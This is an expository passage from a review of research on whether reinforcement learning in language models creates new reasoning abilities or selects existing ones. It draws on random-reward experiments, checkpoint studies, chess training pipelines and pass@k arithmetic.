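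### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, it might work even with poor feedback. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) tried an extreme case, rewarding answers at random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

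Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a probability, which could favour the kinds of answer a model already prefers, such as reasoning in code. Others think Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push Qwen towards retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against the memorisation explanation on the grounds that its own training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. Qwen could still have memorised the test problems, though, and the paper acknowledges that earlier work found contamination on MATH-500.

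In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems so that the model could not rely on stored answers. They applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards had little effect. Later in pre-training, correct rewards improved performance, but random ones still had little effect. Once mid-training began, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too. A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to the score it could reach afterward. With correct rewards, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

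In another experiment, the researchers trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. One came from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best of 16 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
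| Pre-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-trained | Pre-trained | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The averages are more informative than the best runs, because picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses information about which answers are right, which random rewards don't contain. On average, the mid-trained checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the difference must come from the checkpoint itself. A small amount of selected text late in training had made the model much easier to improve. Mao and colleagues argue that this text had made existing knowledge usable. It may also have taught the method directly, since some of it focused on particular tasks.

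### Chess from pre-training to puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to control every stage of training. They pre-trained models of 5 million to a billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, fine-tuned them on puzzles with reasoning traces made up only of moves, and then applied reinforcement learning. The traces set out possible continuations sampled from a pre-trained model rather than from a stronger player. In reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward of 1 only if it got every move in a puzzle right.

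Models with a lower loss after pre-training did better after reinforcement learning. For four model sizes, the researchers fitted the relationship

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the score on single attempts, $L$ is the pre-training loss, $C$ is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The slope $g$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and pre-training tokens $T$, and it was generally steeper for models that had seen more games. Longer pre-training thus went with both a higher score and faster improvement. At the largest reference amount, the rank correlation between pre-training loss and the later score was −0.99.

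The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. The researchers took 14 checkpoints, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with more pre-training reached higher scores and improved faster. This agrees with *Front-Loading Reasoning*, in which early reasoning data still gave an advantage after reinforcement learning. But a model with more pre-training may also be better at learning something new, so these results don't show that later training only selects from what pre-training left.

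The chess results on repeated attempts look more like reinforcement learning selecting among answers the model could already produce. Reinforcement learning always raised the score on single attempts, but in the larger models pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed almost flat and sometimes fell. Spending the same computation on more pre-training could raise pass@16 further.

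Shen and colleagues also tracked how the probability of each legal move changed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. The models' written searches became wider and included better candidate moves, but they did not become deeper. The models still had trouble recovering lines of more than five moves.

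The text used between pre-training and reinforcement learning also matters. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a language model on different kinds of chess text before reinforcement learning. Training it to name the best move directly led to the strongest play afterwards, but its written reasoning did not match the moves it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, and its reasoning matched its moves.

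### Can rare steps add up to a new ability?

Shen and colleagues describe correct moves with a probability below 5% as nearly absent. But a model that gives a move a probability of 4% would play it at least once in 64 attempts about 93% of the time, so by the standard of pass@k it could already find that move.

Later training can enable a model to solve a puzzle it almost never solved before by making it more likely to choose moves it could already find. Suppose a solution takes three moves and the model finds each with a probability of 4%, independently of the others. It then solves the puzzle about once in 15,600 attempts, and has less than a 2% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises each probability to 60%, the model solves the puzzle about 22% of the time.

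Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025) for the more general view that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pre-training into new ones, as when a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) learns to compute f(g(x)). This would meet the earlier test of combining known steps in new ways, even though the model learned all the individual skills from text.

The model would almost never earn a reward for the complete solution, so it would have to improve the separate moves on easier puzzles, where it sometimes succeeds. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that balanced pre-training data leaves hidden abilities that later training can activate, and that reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too hard. Shen and colleagues also cite Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025),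 who studied pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning together and found that the gains depend on how hard the tasks are and how much room pre-training left for improvement.

These conditions help explain why the two sides get different results. Selection is the better description when the base model already solves nearly all the test problems within a few hundred attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so that test could hardly reveal a new ability even if training had created one. Composition can appear when the model knows the steps, rarely combines them, and can practise on easier problems that use them. A fair test would therefore use problems that the base model cannot solve in many thousands of attempts, and a pre-training corpus open enough to confirm that it contains the steps but not the combination.
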